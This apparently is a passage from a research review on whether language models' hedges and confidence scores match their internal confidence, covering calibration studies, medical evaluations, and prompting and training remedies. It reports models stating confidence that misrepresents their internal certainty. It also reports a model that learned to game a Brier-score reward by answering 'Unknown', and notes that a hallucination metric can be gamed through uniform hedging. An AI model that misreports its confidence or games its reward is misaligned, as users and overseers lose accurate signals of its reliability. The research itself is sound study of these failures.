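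How confident a hedged answer sounds also depends on its language. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), native speakers of seven languages gave a range for how confident hedged answers sounded. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ranges than most others to the least certain answers, while Japanese speakers gave lower ranges to the most certain ones. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers in each language, so the gaps may reflect its choice of phrases as well as how people read them. Either way, a conversion from hedges to confidence that was fitted to English would misjudge answers in Japanese.

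### Hedges with nearly the same confidence behind them

A good set of hedges would cover a wide range of internal confidence. To measure this range, Liu and Cohan averaged a model's internal confidence for each hedge, then divided the standard deviation of those averages by their mean. The result, called the coefficient of variation, was between 0.08 and 0.29 across models. It was 0.17 for Qwen3-32B, so if that model's averages had a mean of 0.8, their standard deviation would be about 0.14.

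Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the narrowest spread, at 0.08, and some of the smallest prediction errors. Their hedges may be predictable mainly because the confidence behind them hardly varies. In general, larger models used hedges more consistently but distinguished less between them.

Liu and Cohan argue that the narrow spread does not come from a lack of doubtful answers, because internal confidence on each task generally ranged from 0 to 1. But a range depends only on the highest and lowest values, so it could be 0 to 1 even if a model had high internal confidence in 98 of 100 answers. A hedge used only for the other two would not reach the minimum of ten uses.

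Even when two hedges differ in average confidence, the confidence levels of individual answers overlap. On the questions about obscure people and works, Qwen3-32B's average confidence was 0.66 for "probably" and 0.50 for "possibly", with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.16. If those deviations describe single sentences and the values follow a bell curve, a random "probably" answer would have higher confidence than a random "possibly" answer about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two hedges used interchangeably. The same calculation gives about 93% for spotting hallucinations, so the hedges are much more informative on some tasks than on others.

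Liu and Cohan also ranked each model's hedges by internal confidence and checked whether the order stayed the same across datasets. The table shows the rank correlation with and without unhedged sentences. A correlation of 1 means the order never changed.

| Model | With unhedged sentences | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
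| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models. Most of the apparent order therefore came from whether the models hedged at all. Light's annotators likewise agreed far more on whether a sentence was speculative than on how speculative it was.

The low correlations somewhat exaggerate how inconsistent the rankings are, because chance alone can reverse the order of hedges with close averages, such as 0.92, 0.92 and 0.91. Some larger differences are consistent. In Liu and Cohan's figures for six of Qwen3-32B's hedges, "probably" ranks above "possibly" on all 11 datasets. A reader could reasonably treat a strong hedge from this model as a sign of more confidence than a weak hedge on the same task, but should ignore finer differences.

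Some mismatches come from words that do not always express doubt. GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae with an internal confidence of 0.25, while its average confidence when using "often" on that dataset was 0.89. "Often" expresses frequency rather than doubt, as do some of the cues in GENIA-MK.

### Confidence scores that barely follow the model's probabilities

A larger study shows a similar weakness when models state their confidence as a number. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks. Their measure of "linguistic confidence" was a score that the model gave alongside its answer, from 0 (no belief in the answer) to 10 (full confidence). The results therefore concern self-reported scores, not the choice between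 words such as "may" and "probably".

For the eight tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, Zhang and colleagues measured internal confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. Across models, tasks and prompts, the correlation between this probability and the reported score averaged 0.135 for individual answers. With a correlation of that size, a straight-line fit would account for about 2% of the variation in either quantity.

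The scores often varied too little to carry more information. Many models mostly gave scores of 8 or 10, and instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, often assigned probabilities close to 1 to whatever they chose. When a model's scores varied more, they correlated more strongly with its internal probabilities but were further from them on average.

Instruction tuning had mixed effects.

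| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between score and internal probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between score and internal probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Calibration error of the score | 0.191 | 0.287 |

To calculate calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model reports 90% confidence in 100 answers and gets 80 right, the error is 0.10. The rise from 0.191 to 0.287 means the tuned models' confidence scores matched their accuracy less closely. The small gain in correlation was not statistically significant.

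Base and instruction-tuned models also had different prompts. The prompts for base models included two worked examples with middling scores, either 5 and 6 or 4 and 5, while those for instruction-tuned models included a single format example with a score of 2. Zhang and colleagues found that example scores affect the scores a model gives, so some of the difference in calibration may come from the prompts.

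Irrelevant changes in wording also affected the scores. Zhang and colleagues tested three models by adding short texts before the questions. Some texts criticised the model's previous answers, some praised them, and some were unrelated to the task, such as a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

| Added text | Average score out of 10 | Correlation with internal probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
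| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Request to match the model's own probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark raised the scores, even criticism, which is a reason to be less confident. The scores rose by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, but the correlation fell by a third to a half. Simply asking the model to report its own probabilities made no significant difference.

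The two remaining tasks used open questions, which are closer to ordinary use. For these, Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with semantic entropy, reversed so that a higher value meant more confidence. The correlations they report on trivia questions average about 0.40 for ten instruction-tuned models and 0.19 for the base versions. On questions about a passage in a conversation, the tuned models averaged only 0.08. Reported confidence can therefore track internal confidence moderately well on some tasks, which isn't apparent from an average of 0.135.

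### When hedges fail to mark wrong answers

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* tested actual hedges in newer and larger models. The team asked the models factual questions, both with a plain prompt and with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain. Their small network, trained on human ratings, then converted the wording of each answer into a confidence score. They compared this score with a percentage the model stated and with the agreement among repeated answers.

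The table gives the AUROC for SimpleQA, a set of short and difficult questions, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Hedges, plain prompt | Hedges, told to hedge | Stated percentage | Repeated answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
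| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not reported |

These scores measure accuracy, so a low one could mean that the model was confident in its wrong answers. The last column makes that unlikely for Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b. With the plain prompt, their hedges were no better than chance, but both models contradicted themselves more often when they were wrong, so their behaviour contained information about doubtful answers that their wording left out.

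GPT-5's stated percentages separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but its hedges barely did, even after the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were informative, while its percentages were not. This comparison cannot establish which of the two was faithful, but it shows that a result for numbers, such as Zhang's, may not hold for words.

These figures also give a model credit for declining questions it would have got wrong, even if its hedges are otherwise random, because the paper treats "I don't know" as a confidence of 0. The calibration errors exclude refusals. By that measure, the instruction to hedge cut Claude Sonnet 4's error from 0.54 to 0.20 but left GPT-5's at 0.47. GPT-5 did better on both measures when it had about 1,000 tokens to reason before answering.

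All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may hedge better. The instruction had a large effect on some of them, which suggests that their failures without it were partly due to default style.

### Medical questions

Almost all studies of stated confidence in medicine measure accuracy. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they used a second prompt to have the model rate its certainty in that answer from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain).

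| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident. The average error varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues suggest that questions in preventive medicine may have more ambiguous answers, but they did not control for question difficulty.

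Small differences in this table mean little. Boie and colleagues calculated the error separately for each specialty, and with only 100 questions in each, chance alone creates a gap between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time and always reported 90% confidence would have an average error of about 0.02, and spreading its answers over several confidence levels would raise that error. The 0.003 difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is well within this noise.

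A model can also have a low calibration error while giving high confidence scores to most of its mistakes. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a 2025 study using China's licensing exam for nurses, counted a confidence score of 8 or more as high. GPT-4o gave a high score to 165 of its 166 right answers and to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. DeepSeek V3 did so for 199 of 202 right answers and 33 of 35 wrong ones.

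None of these results shows that the models misreported their confidence, since DeepSeek V3 may have been confident in its wrong answers. Researchers would have to ask each question many times to find out.

Two studies provide indirect evidence by comparing a model's stated confidence with another estimate from the same model. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For every model, the probability of the answer token predicted accuracy better than the confidence the model expressed. The study compared them using the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. For GPT-4o the difference was very small, with scores of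 0.09 for token probability and 0.10 for expressed confidence. Some smaller models were much more overconfident.

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about medical images. Confidence estimated from repeated answers was better calibrated overall than the confidence the models stated. In both studies, stated confidence missed some of the information in the models' behaviour. But the loss was slight in the strongest model tested, and both studies used confidence ratings rather than natural hedges.

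When a model writes a report from a clinical note, the hedges in the note express the doctor's doubt rather than the model's. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models processing clinical text preserve the certainty of each diagnosis. Models often wrote fluent text that kept the facts but changed how certain a diagnosis sounded, and explicitly telling them to preserve uncertainty did not fully prevent this. The benchmark measures fidelity to the source, so a model could pass by copying every "possible" even if its own confidence in the diagnosis was quite different.

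No published medical study seems to compare a model's hedges with its internal confidence. A hospital that wants to know whether "probably benign" matches the model's internal confidence would have to test this itself.

### Why the mismatch arises

A common explanation is preference training, in which people choose between answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty and often prefer a confident answer with a small mistake to an accurate one with a hedge. A reward model, which learns to predict these choices, would then score confident wording higher. The paper is a philosophical argument based on earlier research and does not test a reward model.

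*Relying on the Unreliable*, the 2024 study of how people respond to hedges, also examined preference-training data and found that people were biased against text expressing uncertainty. Terranova and colleagues cite a 2023 study as finding that reward models tend to favour high confidence.

Developers sometimes penalise hedges deliberately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a way to train image-captioning models in which a judge compares the claims in each caption. A model could avoid visible mistakes by making every claim vague, so the method penalises captions with too many expressions such as "possibly", "seems" and "may be". It multiplies the reward by exp(−c × n), where n is the number of these expressions above an allowance that grows with caption length, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If c were 0.2, three hedges above the allowance would cut the reward to 55% of its value.

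This penalty depends on the number of hedges, not on whether the doubt is real. A caption of a blurred photograph may need more hedges than the allowance permits, and the model would then learn to remove honest hedges. But the method's purpose is reasonable, since rewarding vague captions would teach the model to hedge everything.

Training rewards can also push a model's stated confidence too low. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 instead of making an educated guess. The reward was based on the Brier score, which gives no penalty for a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, so the model could avoid a penalty by answering "Unknown" even when it could have made a good guess.

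Comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models do not settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues found that the tuned models' scores were less well calibrated, which fits the explanation. But Terranova and colleagues compared 23 open models and found that instruction tuning generally improved the calibration of confidence stated in words or numbers, while worsening that of internal measures. They attribute the improvement to better instruction following. The base models in Zhang's study had worked examples to copy, which may have made up for their weaker instruction following. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training on preferences, because instruction tuning usually also includes training on written examples.

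Yona, Geva and Matias suggest that models also make confident mistakes because they cannot reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In their simulation, a model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71 would have had to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5% by declining doubtful questions. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have had to withhold about 28%. Developers are often unwilling to accept this loss, so they release models that answer nearly everything.

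This explains why models answer when they should decline, but not why their hedges fail to match their internal confidence. A model can still give a doubtful answer and add "probably" to it. To do that, it only needs to know how confident it is, not which answers are wrong. If developers or users dislike the extra "probably", their preferences are again the explanation.

Preference training plausibly explains missing hedges, as in the 2024 models that never hedged unless told to. It does not explain well the failures that Liu and Cohan found, where models hedged answers in which they had high internal confidence and used the same word for very different levels of confidence. An instruction to hedge and habits copied from human writing fit those failures better. To separate these causes, researchers could train copies of one model on preference data that differ only in how raters treat hedges,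 then compare each copy's wording with its internal confidence. None of the studies described here ran this experiment.

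## Prompting and training models to hedge faithfully

Researchers have tried to make a model's stated confidence match its internal confidence by changing its instructions, training it on well-hedged examples, and rewarding it when the two kinds of confidence match. They usually report success as a rise in the faithfulness score. Since a model can reach 0.75 on that score by hedging everything alike, a rise is weak evidence of success unless the hedges also vary with the model's confidence.

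### The case for hedging errors instead of removing them

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, Yona and colleagues propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. A wrong answer with an appropriate hedge would then be a hypothesis for the reader to check. They argue against trying to prevent all errors without hedging, because a model that declined every doubtful question would withhold too many right answers.

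Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with an internal confidence of 0.6, and 60 of them are right. The confidence score doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, so the model would have to decline all 100 questions to avoid the 40 errors. If it writes "I think" before each answer, the user still gets the 60 right answers, and the 40 wrong ones come with a warning.

Yona and colleagues also consider faithful hedging more achievable than avoiding errors altogether. It only requires a model's wording to match its own confidence, which researchers can in principle compute from the model, whereas avoiding errors requires its answers to match the world. In practice, the available estimates of confidence disagree, so anyone training a model to hedge has to choose one, and its faults carry over into the training.

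The new definition would also let a developer report fewer hallucinations by making the model hedge more, without correcting any false statements. Yona and colleagues reject uniform hedging because it gives the reader no information about any particular answer. They respond to the objection that users prefer confident answers by arguing that a hedge can apply to only part of an answer, such as one date in a long text or one line of code.

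### Prompts about self-knowledge

The simplest remedy is a better instruction. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, from obscure facts to competition mathematics, with no instruction to hedge and with each of four short ones. The models' average faithfulness scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best prompt for each model and dataset. No wording was consistently better than the others. Twelve more elaborate strategies, including worked examples, a shy persona and the promise of a reward, added at most 0.08 to any model's average.

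Liu and colleagues also tried three methods designed to match confidence to accuracy and concluded that such methods harm faithfulness. Fact-and-Reflection, which has the model gather facts and reflect before stating its confidence, scored 0.17 to 0.29 on faithfulness, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for the short instruction alone. SAR, which gives more weight to relevant words when estimating uncertainty, scored 0.10 to 0.17.

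The third method, temperature scaling, adjusts a model's confidence with a single learned number. It raised the score in 8 of 16 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in 5, which does not fit the conclusion. The very low scores of the other two methods are also suspicious, because scores below about 0.25 suggest empty bands. SAR estimates confidence without rewording anything, so its scores probably reflect a change in the estimate more than a change in the hedges.

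The MetaFaith method itself draws on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers describe a strategy, such as telling the model that it has an accurate sense of its own confidence.
2. A "master prompt" asks GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write ten sets of instructions that follow the strategy.
3. The researchers give one of these to the model they want to improve, as a standing instruction for every question.

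The best strategy combined the claim about self-knowledge with a list of 17 phrases and their probabilities, including "almost certain" (0.92), "probably" (0.69) and "unlikely" (0.21). With this strategy, average scores for the 14 models ranged from 0.63 to 0.69, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 for a short instruction. The paper's headline gain of 61% is for one model, Tulu3-70B, which rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Changes in accuracy ranged from −4 to +8 percentage points.

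One odd result inflates some of these gains. With the short instruction, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on the hallucination detection test, probably because of empty bands. With MetaFaith, it scored 0.68. Without that test, its average gain falls from 0.12 to 0.06.

To find out which ingredient mattered, Liu and colleagues tested the claim and the list separately on questions about obscure people and works.

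| Model | Short instruction | With the list | With the claim | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

They call the metacognitive claim crucial, but the list alone produced at least half of the gain in every model. The list may also have made the test easier. Its numbers come from a public survey of probability words, and the judge model's instructions include example ratings that follow the same survey. "Probably" is 0.687 in the list and 0.689 in the judge's example. A model that uses the list therefore writes phrases whose intended values the judge has been given but an ordinary reader has not. This overlap doesn't explain the gains from the metacognitive claim alone.

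The average scores are all below 0.75, so they don't rule out the possibility that the models hedge every answer equally. The main results for these prompts include the faithfulness score and accuracy, but not the correlation between hedging and confidence across individual answers.

Three graduate students in language processing compared MetaFaith with the short instruction on 120 examples, judging which version communicated its confidence better. They preferred MetaFaith in 83% of cases. They saw three answers from each version, so they could notice when a model hedged a claim that it repeated every time. But the test is only a partial check, because three answers are too few to show much about how confident a model is.

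In a later test, Liu and Cohan told four models that they had good metacognitive sensitivity and privileged access to their own uncertainty. In all four, the average internal confidence behind different hedges became more similar. The coefficient of variation fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this could be because the models used more near-synonyms, such as "likely" and "probably", which naturally have similar averages. But if the prompt had helped models reserve each hedge for a particular level of confidence, the averages should have moved further apart.

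### Training on hedges that match sampled answers

A prompt relies on the model to assess itself. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes a method that measures the confidence first and then trains the model to express it. The training examples come from the model's own answers:

1. The model answers each of 5,654 questions about obscure people and works ten times.
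2. For each answer, a program calculates the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
3. A table converts that share into one of nine hedges, from "impossible" (up to 0.1) to "certain" (above 0.9).
4. A second language model works the hedge into the sentence, or a template adds it at the end.

For example, if six of the other nine answers agree, the share is 0.67 and the hedge is "likely". The team then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on these examples, without needing anyone to supply the correct answers. Because the examples include rare answers as well as common ones, the model should keep giving the same answers in the same proportions and learn only how to hedge them.

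The table gives the faithfulness scores for new questions of the same kind.

| Model | Plain prompt | Told to hedge | Trained, hedge at the end | Trained, hedge in the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Tülu3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The skill carried over to other factual questions. After training to put the hedge in the sentence, OLMo2 13B scored 0.76 on real user queries and 0.77 on trivia, compared with 0.60 and 0.59 when it was only told to hedge. Training lowered its accuracy by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. All three sets contain short questions with short answers, so the results do not show that the method works for a medical explanation with several claims.

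A score of 0.78 is barely above the 0.75 for uniform hedging, and the paper does not compare the two. But OLMo2 13B clearly did not hedge everything alike. The paper reports that on the obscure questions, the model used "impossible" in 34% of answers, "almost impossible" in 20%, "somewhat doubtful" in 16%, "very likely" in 7.5% and "certain" in 2%, with the other four hedges making up most of the rest.

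A model that used hedges in these same proportions but at random would score about 0.63 if its internal confidence were evenly spread. The trained model's 0.78 is therefore good evidence that its hedges follow its confidence, even though it scores only slightly higher than a model that always uses the same hedge.

The trained model's wording is worse than its score suggests. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model answered that it was "unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". This is meant as a tentative answer, but most readers would take it as a denial. More than half of the model's answers to the obscure questions named something and then called it impossible or almost impossible. An answer that a model gives one time in ten is a weak guess, and "I don't know, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley" would express that without sounding like a denial. The judge uses the same table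 of hedges as the training data, so it gives the odd wording full credit.

The team also tried a different set of hedges, such as "maybe" and "good chance", and scored 0.80 after adapting the judge's examples to match. The method therefore works with more than one vocabulary, so a developer could choose phrases that read more naturally.

Yona and colleagues point out that fixed training examples reflect what a model knew when they were created. If the model later learns who directed a film, an old example that hedges on the answer trains it to express doubt about something it knows. Developers would have to rebuild the examples after each round of training that changes the model's knowledge.

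### Rewarding the match

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question instead of learning from fixed examples, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In their 2026 paper on metacognitive feedback, Liu and colleagues have the model attach a confidence score to each sentence and reward it when these scores match its internal confidence, which they estimate from repeated answers. They also reward correct answers, factual calibration and proper formatting, so that the model does not lose accuracy as it becomes more faithful.

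They add a bonus for self-assessment. The model predicts what share of its confidence scores are faithful, and the program compares this with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Suppose an answer has four sentences, and three of them have a confidence score close enough to the internal confidence, so the actual share is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.75, Z is 1, and if it predicted 0.25, Z is 0.75. When an answer is more faithful than the average of its group, the program multiplies its lead over that average by 1 + Z. A lead of 0.2 becomes 0.4 with the accurate prediction and 0.35 with the poor one. Answers at or below the average get no such bonus.

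A separate language model then rewrites the answer, turning the scores into hedges that suit the text and its reader. Separating the steps lets a hospital and a children's website use different wording without repeating the training. It also addresses repetitive hedging, since reinforcement learning often makes a model repeat one successful phrase.

Liu and colleagues trained on a single dataset and report improvements of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning on ten tasks. When people compared hedges for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context, they preferred those from the new method to those from the best earlier method 96% of the time on average.

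Answers can vary in wording and still hedge uniformly, though. A rewriter could turn the same score of 0.7 into "probably", "likely" and "I believe", and every answer would express equal doubt. The check on single sentences catches some uniform hedging, because a constant score of 0.5 fails whenever internal confidence is near 0 or 1. But if a model's internal confidence is near 1 for most sentences, always reporting 1 would pass most of the time. The correlation between scores and internal confidence within each task would be a better test than human ratings of style.

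Rewriting can also work without any training. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the hedges in a finished answer and consistently outperforms prompting. It represents stated confidence as a distribution instead of a single number. The hedges can only be as good as the underlying confidence estimate, and the best estimate in the paper's tests required sampling several answers each time. Ji and others instead change the model's internal activity directly. Liu and colleagues (2026) say this method is hard to extend to new settings because it needs probes built in advance and access to the model's weights.

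### When people read the hedges

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* acknowledges that faithful hedging does not correct a model's confident errors. If a model consistently denies a real drug interaction, the faithful answer is to deny it without hedging, which is as dangerous for the patient as a careless answer.

An experiment on a puzzle suggests that a model's hedges can mislead people when they are badly placed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a person telling a model which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place. The person could see the target pattern but not the model's board. 210 people read the exchanges from that person's side and judged whether the model had placed the right piece.

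With the model's usual messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). In a later version, every message also described the chosen piece precisely, and messages about moves known to be wrong included a hedge. People then accepted only 36% of the wrong moves, while still accepting 74% of the right ones. This shows that people respond to hedges, but the description accounts for some of the improvement, and no working system has the information about which of its moves are wrong.

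Poelitz and colleagues also tested a realistic hedge. They asked the model for the probability of each piece and added a hedge when the probability was spread over many pieces. This measure barely separated right moves from wrong ones (AUROC about 0.55), and people who followed the hedges made no better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that a hedge based on such a weak signal can do more harm than good. For example, once some messages carry a warning, people may read the others as safe.

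Much of the failure occurred because the models' confidence predicted their errors poorly. The models reported more uncertainty when instructions were vague, as they should, but their reported uncertainty hardly changed when similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. Hedges that faithfully expressed that uncertainty would have failed to flag many of the added errors. The result applies most directly to tasks where confidence predicts errors as poorly as it did here. Confidence is usually a better predictor on factual questions.

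The participants were also judging recordings, so accepting a bad move had no consequences for them, and they couldn't ask the model questions. In real use, a hedge can start a conversation, but the models rarely started one themselves. When given the recorded instructions and pictures of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification 3.5% of the time and GPT-5 16.7%.

People can also read too much into a hedge. In the 2024 experiment on reliance, participants used an answer only 4% of the time when it followed "I'm not sure, maybe it's". If half of the answers a model introduces this way are right, readers who respond like this discard nearly all of the right ones. Yona and colleagues' argument that hedging preserves useful answers depends on readers checking doubtful answers instead of ignoring them.

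Hedges are also more useful when readers can check the claim. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which numerical confidence scores made people accept the AI's confident recommendations more often than its doubtful ones, but their decisions did not improve. The people struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing that it was unsure gave them nothing better to rely on. By contrast, a patient who reads that a drug interaction is "possible" can ask a pharmacist who knows the answer.

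In the human tests of MetaFaith and metacognitive feedback, people chose which answers they preferred. The tests did not measure whether the improved hedges helped people catch more errors or keep more right answers.

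## An evaluation that uses the lessons of hedge annotation

The BioScope and GENIA-MK annotators followed written rules, and the teams published how often two annotators agreed. The proposal below would apply the same procedure to a model's hedges on biomedical questions and combine it with methods for estimating the model's confidence. No team seems to have run all of it.

The running example is an invented answer to a question about two medicines: "Drug A may raise levels of drug B, which is cleared by CYP3A4, and doctors usually lower the dose." CYP3A4 is an enzyme that breaks down many drugs.

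### The steps

People first label a random sample of the model's answers, perhaps 300. A judge model then labels the same sample, and it labels the remaining answers only if its labels agree closely enough with the human labels.

| Step | What is recorded | By whom | Agreement to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Split the answer | Each claim it makes | Two trained readers, at least one with a biomedical background | F-score for the claims both listed |
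| 2. Fix polarity | Whether the answer affirms the claim, denies it or takes no side | The same two | Kappa |
| 3. Mark cues in context | The words that hedge | The same two | F-score for exact cues |
| 4. Assign scope | The claims each cue covers | The same two | Kappa over pairs of cue and claim |
| 5. Label the source of the doubt | The model, the evidence, another person or "unclear" | The same two | Kappa |
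| 6. Rate strength | Which of two hedged sentences sounds more certain | Five or more of the intended readers | Kappa, with close pairs reported separately |
| 7. Estimate internal confidence | Whether new answers contradict the claim | A judge model, with two readers checking a sample | Kappa |
| 8. Score | The gap between stated and internal confidence | A program | The range of scores under other reasonable rules |

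The readers should save their labels before discussing them, since agreement after discussion is a poor measure of how clear the rules are. A third person then settles the differences. A reasonable minimum is for the judge to match the settled labels as closely as the two readers matched each other. If the readers hardly agree, the rules need rewriting before anyone tests a judge on them.

The example contains three claims, all affirmative: drug A raises levels of drug B, CYP3A4 clears drug B, and doctors usually lower the dose. "May" is a cue. "Usually" is harder to classify, but under the rule used here, words of frequency are part of the claim, not hedges.

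The scope rule is that a cue covers the claim whose main verb it modifies, including the verb's subject and object. This limits "may" to the first claim, while BioScope's broader rule would probably include the enzyme as well. Vincze and colleagues suggest a rule similar to ours for linking BioScope's cues to biological events.

The wording does not show whether "may" reflects the model's own doubt or limited evidence, so the source of the doubt is "unclear". An evaluation should report its results with and without such claims.

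Rabaey and colleagues offer a practical way to rate a new sentence's strength by placing it in an existing ranking of hedges. Their program repeatedly compares the sentence with phrases of about the same estimated strength, using each phrase at most five times. It stops when the sentence's rank has stayed the same for ten rounds, or after 100 rounds. More than two people should then estimate the probabilities that anchor the scale. In the example, "may" has a value of 0.5 and an unhedged claim has a value of 1.

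Suppose the team samples 20 more answers to estimate the model's internal confidence. If 8 of them contradict the first claim, 1 contradicts the second and 6 contradict the third, the confidences are 0.6, 0.95 and 0.7. The method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* compares each claim with the full text of every new answer, so the claims can appear in any order. But many answers may not mention the enzyme, and leaving it out is weak evidence of agreement. It is better to check side remarks like this with a separate question, such as how the body clears drug B.

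A second estimate of a model's internal confidence is worth the extra work. Gani and colleagues ranked the steps of reasoning traces by how confident they sounded and by internal confidence. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.45 when they estimated internal confidence from token probabilities, 0.21 when they used internal activity, and 0.16 when they used sampling. A team that used only one method could report a moderate relationship or almost none, depending on which it chose.

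### One answer, several scores

The gaps between stated and internal confidence in the example are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.30. They average 0.15, so the faithfulness score is 0.85. The table shows the effect of changing one rule while keeping the internal confidences the same. The signed gap in the last column is positive when the answer sounds too sure.

| Rule | Stated confidence | Gaps | Score | Signed gap |
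| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.30 | 0.85 | +0.08 |
| "May" covers the whole sentence | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.20 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| "Usually" is a hedge worth 0.8 | 0.5, 1, 0.8 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.92 | +0.02 |
| "May" is worth 0.3 | 0.3, 1, 1 | 0.30, 0.05, 0.30 | 0.78 | +0.02 |

The answer is slightly overconfident if "may" covers one claim but much too cautious if it covers all three, so the scope rule also changes the direction of the error. If "may" covers the first two claims, as BioScope's rule probably implies, the gaps are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.30, and the score drops to 0.72.

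The 0.92 is also somewhat high. If "usually" is a hedge, the underlying claim is that doctors lower the dose, which is stronger than the claim that they usually do. The new answers might contradict this stronger claim more often, so a careful team would estimate the internal confidence again.

These shifts matter more because they affect models differently. Suppose a second model has the same internal confidences and writes the same sentence with "probably", worth 0.7, in place of "may". Its gaps are also 0.10, 0.05 and 0.30, so the two models tie at 0.85. If the hedge covers the whole sentence, the second model's gaps become 0.10, 0.25 and 0, and its score rises to 0.88 while the first model's falls to 0.75. If instead "may" is worth 0.3, the second model leads by 0.85 to 0.78.

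Testing more questions would not remove this effect, because the same rule shifts the scores in the same direction each time a model uses the construction. A difference of a few hundredths between models therefore means little until the team has settled on its rules and reported how much other reasonable rules change the result. The simplest way to measure that change is to rescore the same answers under each set of rules and check whether the models keep their order.

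An evaluation should also report the score for a constant hedge. Here, a stated confidence of 0.7 for all three claims would leave gaps of 0.10, 0.25 and 0, for a score of 0.88, slightly higher than the original answer's.

### What published evaluations check

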